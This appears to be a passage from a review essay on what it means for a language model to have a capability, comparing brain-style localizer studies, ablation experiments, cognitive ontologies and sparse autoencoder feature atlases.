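Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do X if there are conditions under which it reliably succeeds at X whenever it "tries" to. The conditions include the wording of the prompt and the rule for picking words from the model's probabilities. "Tries" is a technical term that doesn't imply the model wants anything. It means that the best explanation of the model's output is that the output is directed at X.

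This allows for a model that can do something but fails because the prompt is badly worded. It also excludes right answers given for the wrong reason. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but the model hasn't added the numbers. To check whether a model is adding, we can change the input in one way that affects the sum and in another that doesn't. If we replace 23 with 24, a model that adds will answer 58. If we instead replace the "+" with "plus", it will still answer 57.

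The same check works for theory of mind. In one story, Anna leaves her umbrella in the hall, and Ben moves it to the car while she is out. A model asked where Anna will look first should answer "the hall", but it could get every story of this kind right by naming the first place mentioned. If Anna instead watches Ben move the umbrella, the right answer is "the car", and a model using that shortcut gets it wrong.

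Real models do take shortcuts. Harding and Sharadin cite Thomas McCoy and colleagues' 2019 study of BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. BERT mostly relied on simple rules, such as accepting a conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and did much worse on examples designed so that those rules gave the wrong answer. Another group found that GPT-4 had memorized most of a dataset used to test causal reasoning.

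Most evidence about capabilities comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. Such a test should agree with other tests of the same ability, differ from tests of other abilities, and resemble the situations people care about. Harding and Sharadin think every benchmark falls short of these standards in some way, so they keep benchmarks out of their definition of a capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) likewise defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items, regardless of the benchmark's name. A single failure might only mean that a question was ambiguous or that the scoring program misread the answer.

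Testing for a capability by changing inputs has limits. In translation, almost any change to the input matters, so researchers have no irrelevant change to try. The test also can't distinguish two capabilities that would produce the same answers under all conditions. Harding and Sharadin accept that researchers may then have to look inside the model to find out what it is doing. This makes localization circular, because researchers need to know which questions engage a capability before they can look for the parts of the model responsible for it. Neuroscientists face the same circularity when they decide whether two tasks measure one function.

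### Running the brain's localizers on a model

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) defines formal linguistic competence, roughly knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, as the computations that the human brain's language network carries out. A language model has no such network, so the definition applies to it only if something in the model corresponds to that network. The paper argues that something does, at least in part, because researchers can predict activity in the language network from a model's internal activity. But this kind of prediction can succeed even if the two systems work differently.

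In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) looked for a counterpart to the brain's language network, using the same localizer that neuroscientists use. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, each 12 words long, and recorded the running activity vector after every layer. They counted each number in the vector at each layer as a unit, so a model with 32 layers and a vector of 4,096 numbers has 131,072 units. They then ranked the units by how much more active they were for sentences than for made-up words, and set the top-ranked units, up to 1% of the total, to zero.

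With these units disabled, one model continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". When the same number of random units were disabled instead, it wrote the usual ending. Across ten models, disabling even the top 0.125% lowered scores on three language benchmarks by about 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. The units also responded to new material much as the human language network does. Their response was strongest for sentences and weakest for made-up words, with scrambled real words and grammatical nonsense in between. They also responded less to equations and computer code than to sentences.

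The models depend on these units, but it isn't clear that they depend on them for language in particular. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model without them can't understand its input, so it can't do any task given in words. People with damage to their language areas, by contrast, can often still do arithmetic and reason about other minds. The model's language units may be more like the brainstem, which people need for everything they do, including recognizing faces.

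AlKhamissi and colleagues then tried two other localizers. The theory-of-mind localizer compared ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs, a contrast that works well in brains. The other compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic to find a counterpart of the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal regions that become more active as tasks get harder. The researchers again disabled the top 1% of units, this time in ten models, and tested the models on mathematics problems and false-belief questions. Disabling the units picked by the arithmetic localizer had the expected effect in only three models, and disabling those picked by the theory-of-mind localizer did so in four.

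Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* with 16 models, five of which could also process images. These models had 3 to 90 billion parameters, compared with at most 13 billion in the first study. The researchers compared the top 1% of units with random units and with the least active ones on three theory-of-mind benchmarks and three mathematical ones.

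Disabling the top units did not lower scores significantly more than disabling the control units on any benchmark. On one set of mathematics problems, disabling the least active units lowered scores significantly more than disabling the top units. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, disabling the units from the arithmetic localizer lowered scores more than disabling those from the theory-of-mind localizer.

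The last result is hard to explain by saying that false-belief questions are difficult and so depend on a general system for hard tasks. If that were the reason, the arithmetic units should also have mattered for mathematics, but they mattered no more than random ones. The comparison with the least active units is harder to interpret, because a unit can carry information by having low activity. If false-belief stories lower a unit's activity, it may end up in the "least active" group even though the model uses it. The comparison with random units doesn't have this problem, and the localizers did no better than random selection either.

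### A larger set of stories

Ten stories is a small set, but Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) used 1,400 new items in *On Emergent Social World Models*. They tested whether 20 models use the same parts for theory of mind and for pragmatic reasoning, which is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. They had GPT-5 write the items, modelled on materials from brain-imaging studies. The items formed four sets, covering false beliefs, irony and deceit, moral responsibility, and economic games. The researchers built eight localizers from these sets, some from a single set and some from a combination.

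They disabled at most 1% of the units, and only those with a statistically significant response. As a control, they disabled the same number of units that responded least to the contrast. Averaged over all models and localizers, disabling the theory-of-mind units lowered scores on both theory of mind and pragmatics, but only slightly more than the control did. In their statistical model, the effect on theory of mind was 0.25, only 0.06 more than the effect of the control, so it seems that disabling almost any units would have caused most of the damage.

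Only three of the eight localizers beat their controls, one of them marginally. Two used the false-belief stories and the third used the economic games. Localizers using the irony and deceit items, which one would expect to matter most for pragmatics, did no better than their controls, a result Tsvilodub and colleagues call puzzling. The overall analysis found no clear loss on general language benchmarks, but it couldn't establish that the loss on pragmatics was larger than the loss on language.

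They also tested some models on entity tracking, or keeping track of where things are as a text describes changes. Disabling the units from the false-belief and game localizers affected entity tracking about as much as it affected theory of mind, while other abilities, such as reasoning by analogy, declined less consistently. This makes sense because, to say where Anna will look for her umbrella, a model has to track where the umbrella was, where it is now and which move she saw. The units could track such details in any text, whether or not it involves minds. "Theory of mind" would then be a poor name for them, even though they help with every theory-of-mind test.

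### Testing a linguist's categories

Localizers have worked better for narrower categories. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. They used BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 pairs of nearly identical sentences for each phenomenon, one grammatical and one not. Linguists had grouped the phenomena into 12 categories on theoretical grounds, but nobody had tested the grouping with this kind of evidence.

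They first checked that the method gives stable results. When they split the pairs for one phenomenon in half and ran the localizer on each half, 63% to 95% of the selected units were the same, compared with 1% expected by chance. When they randomly relabelled grammatical sentences as "ungrammatical", the overlap fell to about 1%, so the method wasn't just picking units with unusually large activity. Disabling the units for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on new sentences by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop varied widely between models, from 20.9 points in one to 0.8 in another.

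Some of the linguists' categories held together and others did not. In English, the clear successes were three kinds of agreement:

- between a determiner and its noun ("this boy", "those boys")
- between a subject and its verb
- between a pronoun such as "herself" and the person it refers to

Phenomena within these categories shared 69%, 40% and 23% of their units respectively. The three categories also shared 15% to 23% of their units with one another, but only 6% to 8% with other phenomena. Phenomena that linguists classify as "quantifiers" or "irregular forms" shared hardly any units, although each phenomenon had its own stable set. No unit in any model was among the top 1% for all 67 phenomena, which is evidence against a general "syntax" component.

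Agreement also stood out in Russian and Chinese, though less uniformly. But one control makes it less certain that the shared units respond specifically to grammar. Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs in correct sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which changes the meaning but leaves the grammar intact. The units that responded to these changes had a 13% overlap with the agreement units. This is only slightly below the 15% overlap between some pairs of agreement categories, so part of the overlap between those categories may come from units that respond to any odd or unexpected word.

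Even so, this is a good way to test a category. The researchers took a grouping that someone had proposed for other reasons and used a test that it could fail, as it did in some places. A localizer for "language" as a whole, which compares sentences with gibberish, is unlikely to show that the category is wrong.

### Following the answer instead of the response

The strongest evidence for human-like divisions comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026). Han and colleagues recount that Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, earlier the same year, compared circuits for formal linguistic tasks, such as grammar and word meaning, with circuits for functional ones, such as reasoning and recalling facts, and found some separation. Han and colleagues object that "functional" combines abilities that depend on quite different brain networks,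 so they divided reasoning into three domains.

They assembled 46 tasks: eight for language, 20 for formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine for physical reasoning and nine for social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. In one language task, the model must continue "The keys on the table" with "are" and "The key on the table" with "is". They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, and for each model used only the pairs in which it got both problems right.

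For every neuron, they calculated a score:

score = (activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient here measures how much the model's preference for the original answer over the alternative changes with a neuron's activity. This method, attribution patching, estimates what activation patching would show without patching every neuron separately. Suppose two neurons both have activity 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key". If the first has a gradient of 0.5 and the second a gradient of 0, their scores are 1 and 0. A localizer would rank them equally because it measures only the difference in activity.

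Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, which is between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Two sets of 2,000 neurons would therefore share about 457 neurons within a domain and 117 across domains, compared with 2 by chance. The domains clearly differ, but calling them "modules" may go too far, because two tasks in the same domain typically share less than a quarter of their top neurons, and tasks in different domains still share far more than chance.

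They then disabled the top neurons for one task and tested the model on another. On average, accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 when they didn't.

| Domain of the disabled neurons | Loss on other tasks in that domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
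| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant. In one example of longer writing, disabling language neurons damaged the grammar of an answer but left its physics correct, and disabling physical reasoning neurons did the reverse.

"Disabling" here meant patching in the neurons' activity from the alternative version of the problem. This doesn't just remove information, since it also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Han and colleagues repeated the experiment in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, with the two more usual kinds of ablation. The losses within each domain became much smaller:

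| Domain | Alternative activity | Average activity | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The losses were still larger within domains than across them, so the pattern doesn't depend on the method. But the last two columns best show how much a model depends on its "social reasoning neurons", and there its score drops by less than two points without them.

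### Why the experiments disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Units | Reason for choosing a unit | Share disabled | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Numbers in the running vector | More active for one set of texts | Up to 1% | Random units |
| Jamaa and colleagues | Numbers in the running vector | More active for one set of texts | 1% | Random and least active units |
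| Tsvilodub and colleagues | Numbers in the running vector | Responds differently to two sets of texts | Up to 1% | Least responsive units |
| Kryvosheieva and colleagues | Numbers in the running vector | Responds differently to good and bad grammar | 1% | Random units |
| Han and colleagues | Neurons | Estimated effect on the answer | 0.1% | Neurons for other domains |

Researchers probably failed to find theory-of-mind units partly because they used too few stimuli. They rank units by a t-statistic, which is the difference between two averages divided by its estimated uncertainty. Suppose a unit's activity is half a standard deviation higher for belief stories than for photograph stories. With ten stories of each kind, its expected t-statistic is about 1.1. A unit that responds equally to both kinds has a 1% chance of exceeding 2.55, and the responsive unit would exceed that only about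 one time in ten. With 240 items of each kind, the responsive unit's expected t-statistic is 5.5, and researchers would almost never miss it.

In a model with 131,072 units, about 1,300 would exceed 2.55 by chance, which is as many as the researchers disable. So with ten stories, the "theory-of-mind units" could be mostly noise. Ten stories are enough in the brain, probably in part because each voxel averages over many neurons that tend to do similar things. A single number in a model's activity vector is not averaged in this way.

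Using more stimuli doesn't solve the problem by itself, since the results were still modest with 1,400 items. How closely the contrasted stimuli match also matters. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used the same kind of unit as AlKhamissi and colleagues and ranked units in much the same way, but they used pairs of almost identical sentences. By contrast, a story about a person's false belief differs from one about an old photograph in topic, characters and vocabulary, and a unit could respond to any of these differences.

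Another advantage of attribution patching is that it leaves out units with no influence on the answer. A localizer selects units by correlation alone, and the researcher learns only afterwards whether they affect the answer. In Guo and colleagues' tests, correlation predicted the effects of interventions poorly.

The results also depend on the type of unit. Because of superposition, any one number in the running vector probably contributes to many features, so setting it to zero slightly damages many things. A neuron has a narrower role because it adds to the vector along one direction, though it can also be polysemantic. The number of neurons a researcher counts matters too. When Han and colleagues raised the cutoff from the top 0.1% of neurons to the top 5%, the ratio of overlap within domains to overlap across them fell from 4.3 to 1.4.

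These differences also explain an apparent contradiction about language. AlKhamissi and colleagues concluded that a model can't do anything without its language units, whereas Han and colleagues disabled language neurons and hardly affected reasoning. Both groups call their units "language", but only the units AlKhamissi and colleagues found are necessary for reading the question. Comparing sentences with gibberish finds whatever a model needs to process meaningful text. Comparing "key" with "keys" finds neurons that carry one grammatical distinction, because everything the two prompts share, including the fact that they are readable English, cancels out.

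Finally, the choice of comparison determines what a study can show. If disabling the selected units hurts performance on a task more than disabling random ones, the selected units matter for that task. To show that they are specific to it, a researcher has to compare them with units that matter for something else, as Han and colleagues did. Jamaa and colleagues made the same kind of comparison between arithmetic and theory of mind, and the localizer failed. We can't tell which change in method explains the different results, because nobody has yet tested each change separately on the same tasks and models.

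### Does the 2026 result vindicate the human categories?

Han and colleagues conclude that models develop the same modular organization as the human brain. But the four groups they found could also arise because tasks within a domain resemble each other. Physical problems mention objects and materials, social ones mention people and feelings, and neurons that respond to these topics would produce the same groups.

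They tested this in two ways. First, they ran the whole procedure on GPT-2 small, which has learned these words but can't solve most of the problems. It got both versions right for 77% of the language pairs but for only 3% to 9% of the reasoning pairs, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it tended to give both versions the same answer. Overlap within domains was still 2.7 times the overlap across them, but the ratio fell to 1.6 when they left out the language tasks. So the vocabulary and the pairing of the problems don't produce the three reasoning groups in every model.

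This control is weaker than it looks, because if a model prefers the same answer whichever version it reads, attribution patching has little difference to trace. The result shows that the groups appear in models that can answer the questions, but not how those models answer them. In one of the social tasks, Ali goes to the gym every day and the model has to say what Ali wants. The answer is to exercise, or to study if Ali goes to the library instead. A model could answer correctly by associating gyms with exercise. Few of the nine social tasks would separate reasoning about thoughts from knowledge of other facts about people, as Saxe and Powell's comparison did in the brain. GPT-2 may have failed because it wasn't trained to answer questions in this format.

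For the second control, Han and colleagues measured how similar the prompts for different tasks were, using four methods that ranged from counting shared words to comparing the meanings of whole sentences. When they sorted the tasks into four groups by neuron overlap, the groups matched their four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Sorting by prompt similarity gave at most 0.39. Belonging to the same domain also still predicted neuron overlap after they accounted for prompt similarity. The coefficient was between 0.38 and 0.47 for three of the methods, but only 0.14 for the one that compares whole sentences. The lower coefficient is still statistically significant, but it suggests that an even better measure of similarity might explain more of the overlap.

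These measures also cover only the questions, because Han and colleagues scored each neuron at the last word before the answer, where a model is preparing to write a number, a verb form or the name of a feeling. Tasks in the same domain often call for the same kind of answer, so they could share neurons for producing it. Arithmetic provides some evidence against this explanation, because problems written in digits and problems spelled out in words drew on the same neurons even though their answers look different. Similar evidence for the other domains would help. Seven of the nine physical tasks share one template, with two worked examples followed by a third case, and three of the social tasks use a similar one. If those three share more neurons with the physical tasks than with the other social tasks, the format matters more than the domain.

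The choice of tasks also affects the main results. Formal reasoning accounts for 20 of the 46 tasks and 380 of the 580 comparisons within a domain, and it has the largest losses. Weighting the four domains equally lowers the average loss within a domain from 25.9 points to about 19. Nine of the formal tasks are arithmetic, and it would be surprising if adding two numbers and adding three used different neurons. The grouping into four also partly reflects the researchers' choice, because they told the algorithm to produce four groups. The match between those groups and the domains shows that the human division is a good one, but three or seven groups might fit just as well.

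The four domains may not be the brain's categories. Han and colleagues assigned tasks to domains based on what neuroscientists know about each brain network in general, and they acknowledge that many of the tasks have never been tested on people in a brain scanner. The most doubtful match is between formal reasoning and the multiple demand network, which in people responds to difficulty in many kinds of task. If models had a counterpart to this network, disabling it should also harm difficult physical and social reasoning. But disabling the formal reasoning neurons lowered scores in the other domains by only 3 points. Either the other tasks were too easy to need such a network, or the models separate formal reasoning more cleanly than the brain does. The second possibility would be good evidence that models have modules, but it would count against the claim that they mirror the brain.

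Han and colleagues also see the result as convergence, like the wings that evolved separately in birds and bats. They argue that because models don't have to save energy by keeping neurons quiet, the need to keep computations from interfering with each other may be enough to produce modules. The argument about energy seems right, but the convergence is less independent than that of wings because the models learned from text that people wrote. People write about physics, feelings and computer code largely in different places and with different words, so a network trained on all of it might develop the same divisions even if its methods were nothing like ours.

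Still, these results are much harder to dismiss than the earlier ones. The same pattern appeared in all six models, at every cutoff and with each kind of ablation, and ablating the neurons affected tasks that the researchers hadn't used to find them. I expect the division between language and formal reasoning to hold up under better controls, since it has the largest effects in both directions. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the earlier localizers also worked poorly.

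A better test would keep the text the same and change only what the model has to work out. Tsvilodub and colleagues did this with their economic games. In one story, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch changes the offer to 1 euro and Ben angrily rejects it. The model is then asked either what Ben believes about Nora or how much money he ends up with. Comparing the two cancels out the topic, characters and vocabulary, leaving mainly the reasoning about Ben's mind. Disabling the units found by this localizer hurt theory of mind more than disabling the control units. It also lowered scores on the general language benchmarks, an effect not clearly seen with any of the other seven localizers.

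## Can the categories be learned from the system itself?

Researchers who run localizers on language models begin with categories people already have, such as grammar or social reasoning. Their experiments can show that a category fits a model badly, but can't reveal a better one that nobody has thought of. The alternative is to take many measurements, let a statistical method sort them into groups, and name the groups afterwards. Psychologists have long studied personality and emotion this way, and neuroscientists have applied similar methods to brain scans. Interpretability researchers do something like this when they train a sparse autoencoder.

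### Writing the categories down

A list of mental functions is easier to revise once someone has written it down. Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016), in *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies*, contrast psychology with biology, where a shared database called the Gene Ontology defines more than 26,000 biological processes. Psychologists had nothing like it. Poldrack and Yarkoni collected four published definitions of working memory, which describe it, respectively, as a use of information, a process of keeping information active, a system that provides access to information, and a capability. Researchers who mean such different things by a term are unlikely to find the same brain regions for it.

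To fix this, Poldrack and others built the Cognitive Atlas, an online database that researchers can edit like Wikipedia. It lists mental concepts separately from tasks. A relation called "measured by" links a concept to a particular comparison within a task, because one task can measure several things. In the Sternberg task, for example, people see a few items and, after a delay, say whether a test item was among them. Comparing lists of similar-sounding items with lists of dissimilar ones might measure the phonological loop, a proposed short-term store for speech sounds. Comparing test items that were on the list with ones that weren't might reveal more about how people decide.

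With enough entries, the Atlas could expose disputes that are only about words. Suppose two researchers disagree about whether some memory store is part of working memory. If each lists the tasks they think measure working memory, the lists may show that they agree about every task and differ only in how widely they apply the label.

But the Atlas records what researchers believe a comparison measures, and they may be wrong. It is also not the only such list. Hastings, Frishkoff and colleagues (2014), in *Interdisciplinary perspectives on the development, integration, and application of cognitive ontologies*, searched a collection of biomedical ontologies for "memory" and found over 150 terms in 30 of them. They also found that basic terms like "memory" sometimes had conflicting definitions.

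Poldrack and Yarkoni want large datasets to correct the list, but they don't think anyone can read the right categories off the brain alone, because the best way to divide the brain by its activity may not match any division useful in psychology. They would still give biology some weight. Suppose one psychological model explains 92% of the variation in some behaviour with one parameter, and another explains 93% with eight. We would normally choose the first, but they would probably choose the second if each of its eight parameters corresponded neatly to something in the brain. They know of no algorithm for deciding when to give up a concept, and they doubt there is a single correct list.

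### Which labels can a scan tell apart?

One way to use brain data is to keep only the labels that scans can distinguish. In 2010 Lenartowicz, Poldrack and colleagues tried this on "cognitive control", roughly the ability to direct one's thoughts and actions towards a goal. They took four terms that often appear alongside it in published abstracts: response selection, response inhibition, working memory and task switching. They then collected brain activity data from the BrainMap database for studies of each term, and tested whether the activity pattern predicted which term a study belonged to.

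"Response selection" was the most distinguishable term. The researchers concluded that it probably refers to a real process, and that less distinguishable terms might refer to functions "manifest only in the minds of cognitive scientists".

In *Semantics and Metaphysics in Informatics*, Figdor (2011) objects that a term could also fail because researchers use a mix of tasks to measure what it names. If half the studies of "task switching" used one kind of task and half used another, their scans would look inconsistent even if the process behind each kind were real. She argues that a useful list of mental functions first needs a systematic list of tasks, in which all tasks with the same name, such as "Simon task", are the same in the ways that matter.

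The objection seems right, and the Simon task illustrates it. It was one of the tasks grouped under response selection, but psychologists also use it to measure response inhibition. Moving it from one group to the other would change the data for both terms, and perhaps their ranking. So the scans helped researchers choose among four labels, but people had already chosen those labels and sorted the tasks.

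In *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* (2018), Varoquaux, Schwartz and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by labelling the tasks themselves. They gathered almost 7,000 brain maps from 837 people in 30 studies and tagged each map with terms such as "faces", "digits", "left hand" and "calculation". They then trained a decoder to predict the tags, holding out three studies at a time for testing. The decoder could identify terms in the held-out studies, so it wasn't relying only on the quirks of one experiment.

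However, most of these terms describe what people saw, heard or did with their hands. Varoquaux and colleagues could only use terms that appeared in several of their studies, and the studies had little high-level cognition in common. They added only one term from the Cognitive Atlas, "language". They therefore succeeded with categories that hardly anyone disputes, which is little evidence about whether response inhibition is a single process.

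### Categories from what scientists write

Another source of data is the scientific literature. Ansarinia, Schrater and Cardoso-Leite (2022) used automated text analysis on 385,705 abstracts to place cognitive control tasks and constructs in a single representation, partly because they thought expert reviews could be biased. In a 2012 study that Poldrack and Yarkoni describe, Poldrack and colleagues ran a topic model on the articles in Neurosynth. A topic model finds sets of words that tend to occur in the same documents. One set included "narrative", "discourse", "comprehension" and "memory", and articles that used these words tended to report activity in left-hemisphere language areas.

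The program put "memory" in a topic about understanding stories without anyone assigning it there. But it was given only terms that the researchers had selected as psychological, and it grouped them by how scientists write. Poldrack and Yarkoni found 99 abstracts containing the phrase "N-back working memory task", although there are serious doubts about whether the n-back task measures working memory. A program that analyzes those abstracts will put the task and the construct close together, even if the doubters are right. Text analysis can therefore remove one reviewer's bias, but not a mistake that most of the field shares.

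### What 59 tests showed about self-regulation

Measuring people directly avoids this. Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues (2019), in *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, gave 522 people 37 behavioural tasks and 22 questionnaires. Many were supposed to measure self-regulation, the ability to control one's behaviour for the sake of longer-term goals. Others were supposed to measure something else, so that the results could show what falls outside self-regulation, or that it isn't a single ability.

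The researchers extracted 193 scores per person and used factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying quantities that would explain why some scores rise and fall together across people. If everyone who is quick on one task is also quick on nine others, a single "speed" factor can account for all ten scores.

The tasks and questionnaires were almost unrelated, so Eisenberg and colleagues analysed them separately and found 5 factors for the tasks and 12 for the questionnaires. The questionnaires modestly predicted real-life outcomes, with different factors predicting different outcomes, but the tasks mostly did not. Eisenberg and colleagues concluded that self-regulation is not a coherent construct. Noisy scores can't be the whole explanation, because when 150 of the participants repeated everything within four months, their factor scores were quite stable.

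This is the strongest of these results because the data could count against the inherited category, and they did. The list of replacements is much less secure. For example, the "agreeableness" factor disappeared when the researchers removed one personality questionnaire. Three of the task factors matched the parameters of a standard model of quick decisions, partly because the researchers had included estimates of those parameters among the scores. The parameters are how fast evidence accumulates, how much evidence a person requires before choosing, and how long seeing and moving take. The method also depends on differences between people, so it would miss a mechanism that worked equally well in everyone.

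Neither working memory nor self-control had a factor of its own, but this doesn't count against them, and a small example shows why. Suppose each person has a speed *s* and a caution *c*, and two tasks give these scores:

task 1 = *s* + *c*

task 2 = *s* − *c*

We could also say that each person has two other traits, *t* and *u*, where *t* = *s* + *c* and *u* = *s* − *c*. Then task 1 measures *t*, task 2 measures *u*, and both descriptions fit every score equally well. We can learn from the data that two quantities are enough, but not which two. Geometrically, the data determine the plane but not the axes. Eisenberg and colleagues say that the plane (or, with more factors, the subspace) is what matters, and that statisticians choose the axes mainly to make them easy to interpret.

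They therefore also looked for clusters of nearby scores. In the questionnaires, self-control did emerge as a branch of two neighbouring clusters. But the clusters shifted somewhat with small changes to the factors, and four of the task clusters were too ambiguous to name.

### The vocabulary of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder starts with fewer human categories than any of these studies. Researchers give it a model's activity on large amounts of text, with no tasks and no labels. For an activity vector *x*, it calculates the strengths *f* of its features and then a rebuilt vector *x̂*:

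*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

*x̂* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

*W*₁ and *W*₂ are tables of weights, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are constant vectors. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so every feature is either inactive or positive. Each column of *W*₂ is the direction of one feature, and these columns are the vocabulary. In a common version, training adjusts all the weights to minimize

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … )

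The first term is the squared distance between the original activity and the rebuilt one. The second penalizes the use of features, and the researcher chooses its weight, λ. The columns of *W*₂ are fixed at length 1 because otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing the rebuilt activity, by making the strengths tiny and the columns long. Typically, fewer than 1% of the features are active on any given input.

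The penalty favors some axes over others, which factor analysis could not do in the example above. If the activity is usually (1, 0) or (0, 1), features in those two directions incur a smaller penalty, because one feature at strength 1 is enough to rebuild either pattern. With features at 45 degrees to them, rebuilding (1, 0) takes two features at strength 0.71. But the penalty favors short descriptions of the activity, and nothing in the formula refers to concepts or to what the model later does with the activity.

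### Splitting and absorption

Suppose a model's activity is (1, 0.3) on algebra texts and (1, −0.3) on calculus texts. The first number registers mathematics in general, and the second distinguishes the two kinds. Here is the cost of three possible vocabularies, with λ = 0.1 and the features as strong as they need to be for the best reconstruction:

| Features | Squared error | Total strength | Cost |
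|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Mathematics, plus one for each kind's difference from the average | 0 | 1.30 | 0.13 |
| Algebra and calculus | 0 | 1.04 | 0.10 |

A sparse autoencoder with room for one feature will learn "mathematics". With more room, it does best to replace that feature with "algebra" and "calculus", which is called feature splitting. Most people would describe the activity with the general concept "mathematics" and something to mark the kind. That description needs two active features where "algebra" or "calculus" alone needs one, so it incurs a larger sparsity penalty.

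Unlike this one, some splits don't make sense. Kim and colleagues report that Chanin and colleagues found features that seem to track a concept but have arbitrary exceptions, on which another feature is active instead. Chanin's group called this absorption. In the pair of features that divided words beginning with "sta", for example, one covered every such word except "state".

The penalty can explain this too. Suppose "station" produces the activity (1, 0), where the first number represents the prefix, and "state" produces (1, 1), where the second represents what is special about that word. The sensible vocabulary has one feature for each number, so on "state" both are active at strength 1, for a total of 2. If the second feature instead points along (0.71, 0.71), it can rebuild "state" alone at strength 1.41. The prefix feature can then stay inactive on "state" if its strength is the first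 number minus the second, which is 1 for "station" and 0 for "state". The reconstruction is still perfect and the penalty is lower. Training therefore favours a prefix feature that is inactive on "state", although the model represents the prefix equally for both words.

So the vocabulary depends on how many features the researcher allows. It can also depend on chance, because training starts from random weights. The network that did modular addition represented each number as an angle, so its activity lay on circles. An autoencoder might have eight features spaced evenly around one such circle. Turning all eight by 20 degrees would give a different vocabulary with practically the same loss, so two training runs could easily produce different vocabularies. A researcher who named the features would find one that responded to numbers near 17 in the first run and none that did in the second.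 The features from both runs would still lie in the same plane, the one that contains the circle.

Eisenberg and colleagues had the same problem with axes. A claim that a model uses a certain plane could still hold after retraining even if a claim about a single feature did not. Training several autoencoders with different sizes and starting weights is a reasonable check on whether a feature is more than an accident, but it wouldn't detect absorption, because the training objective rewards absorption in every run. To detect it, someone has to look at the exceptions. Kim and colleagues mention that Templeton and colleagues manually compared neighbouring features in autoencoders of different sizes to see whether the splits were meaningful.

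### Building an atlas of a language model

Tens of thousands of features per layer are too many to serve as a list of functions. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, group them into larger units. They built their main atlas, for Google's small model Gemma2-2B, in six steps:

1. They searched 5,683 conference papers on language models for the capabilities that researchers test and the datasets used to test them. After merging similar terms they had 45 capabilities, such as "verification" and "causal reasoning".
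2. They ran the model on questions and answers from these datasets and recorded how active each autoencoder feature was in each sentence of the answers.
3. They clustered features that responded to the same sentences. This gave 270 groups, which they call parcels, after the regions of a brain atlas.
4. A language model named and described each parcel, using its keywords, the datasets it responded to and its 50 strongest examples.
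5. They scored how closely each parcel was linked to each capability.
6. They arranged the capabilities in four levels, from perception through representation and abstraction to application. For this they drew on Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme that educators use to rank learning objectives by complexity.

The clustering in the third step doesn't use the list of capabilities, so the parcels could in principle have differed from what anyone expected. But the features could only respond to the datasets, which came from the same papers as the capabilities. If no benchmark tests some function, no parcel will represent it. Sun and colleagues also discarded features active in fewer than 3% of the sentences. This would probably have removed a good deception detector, since few benchmark answers are deceptive.

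The number 270 also depends partly on how easily the parcels could be described in words, not just on the model itself. Sun and colleagues tried every multiple of ten from 10 to 300 and chose the one with the best combined score. The statistical quality of the clusters made up 40% of that score. The rest came from a language model's ratings of how good the parcels' descriptions were and how little they overlapped.

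Wording matters even more for the links between parcels and capabilities. Half of each link's score comes from data on how active the parcel is on the capability's datasets and how much the model's answers change when researchers strengthen or suppress the parcel. The other half is the similarity between the parcel's description and the capability's description. Both halves are in standard units, where 0 is average. A parcel that scores 0 on the data and 2 on the wording would get a link of 1, while one that scores 1 on the data and 0 on the wording would get only 0.5, despite having better evidence.

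### What the tests of the atlas support

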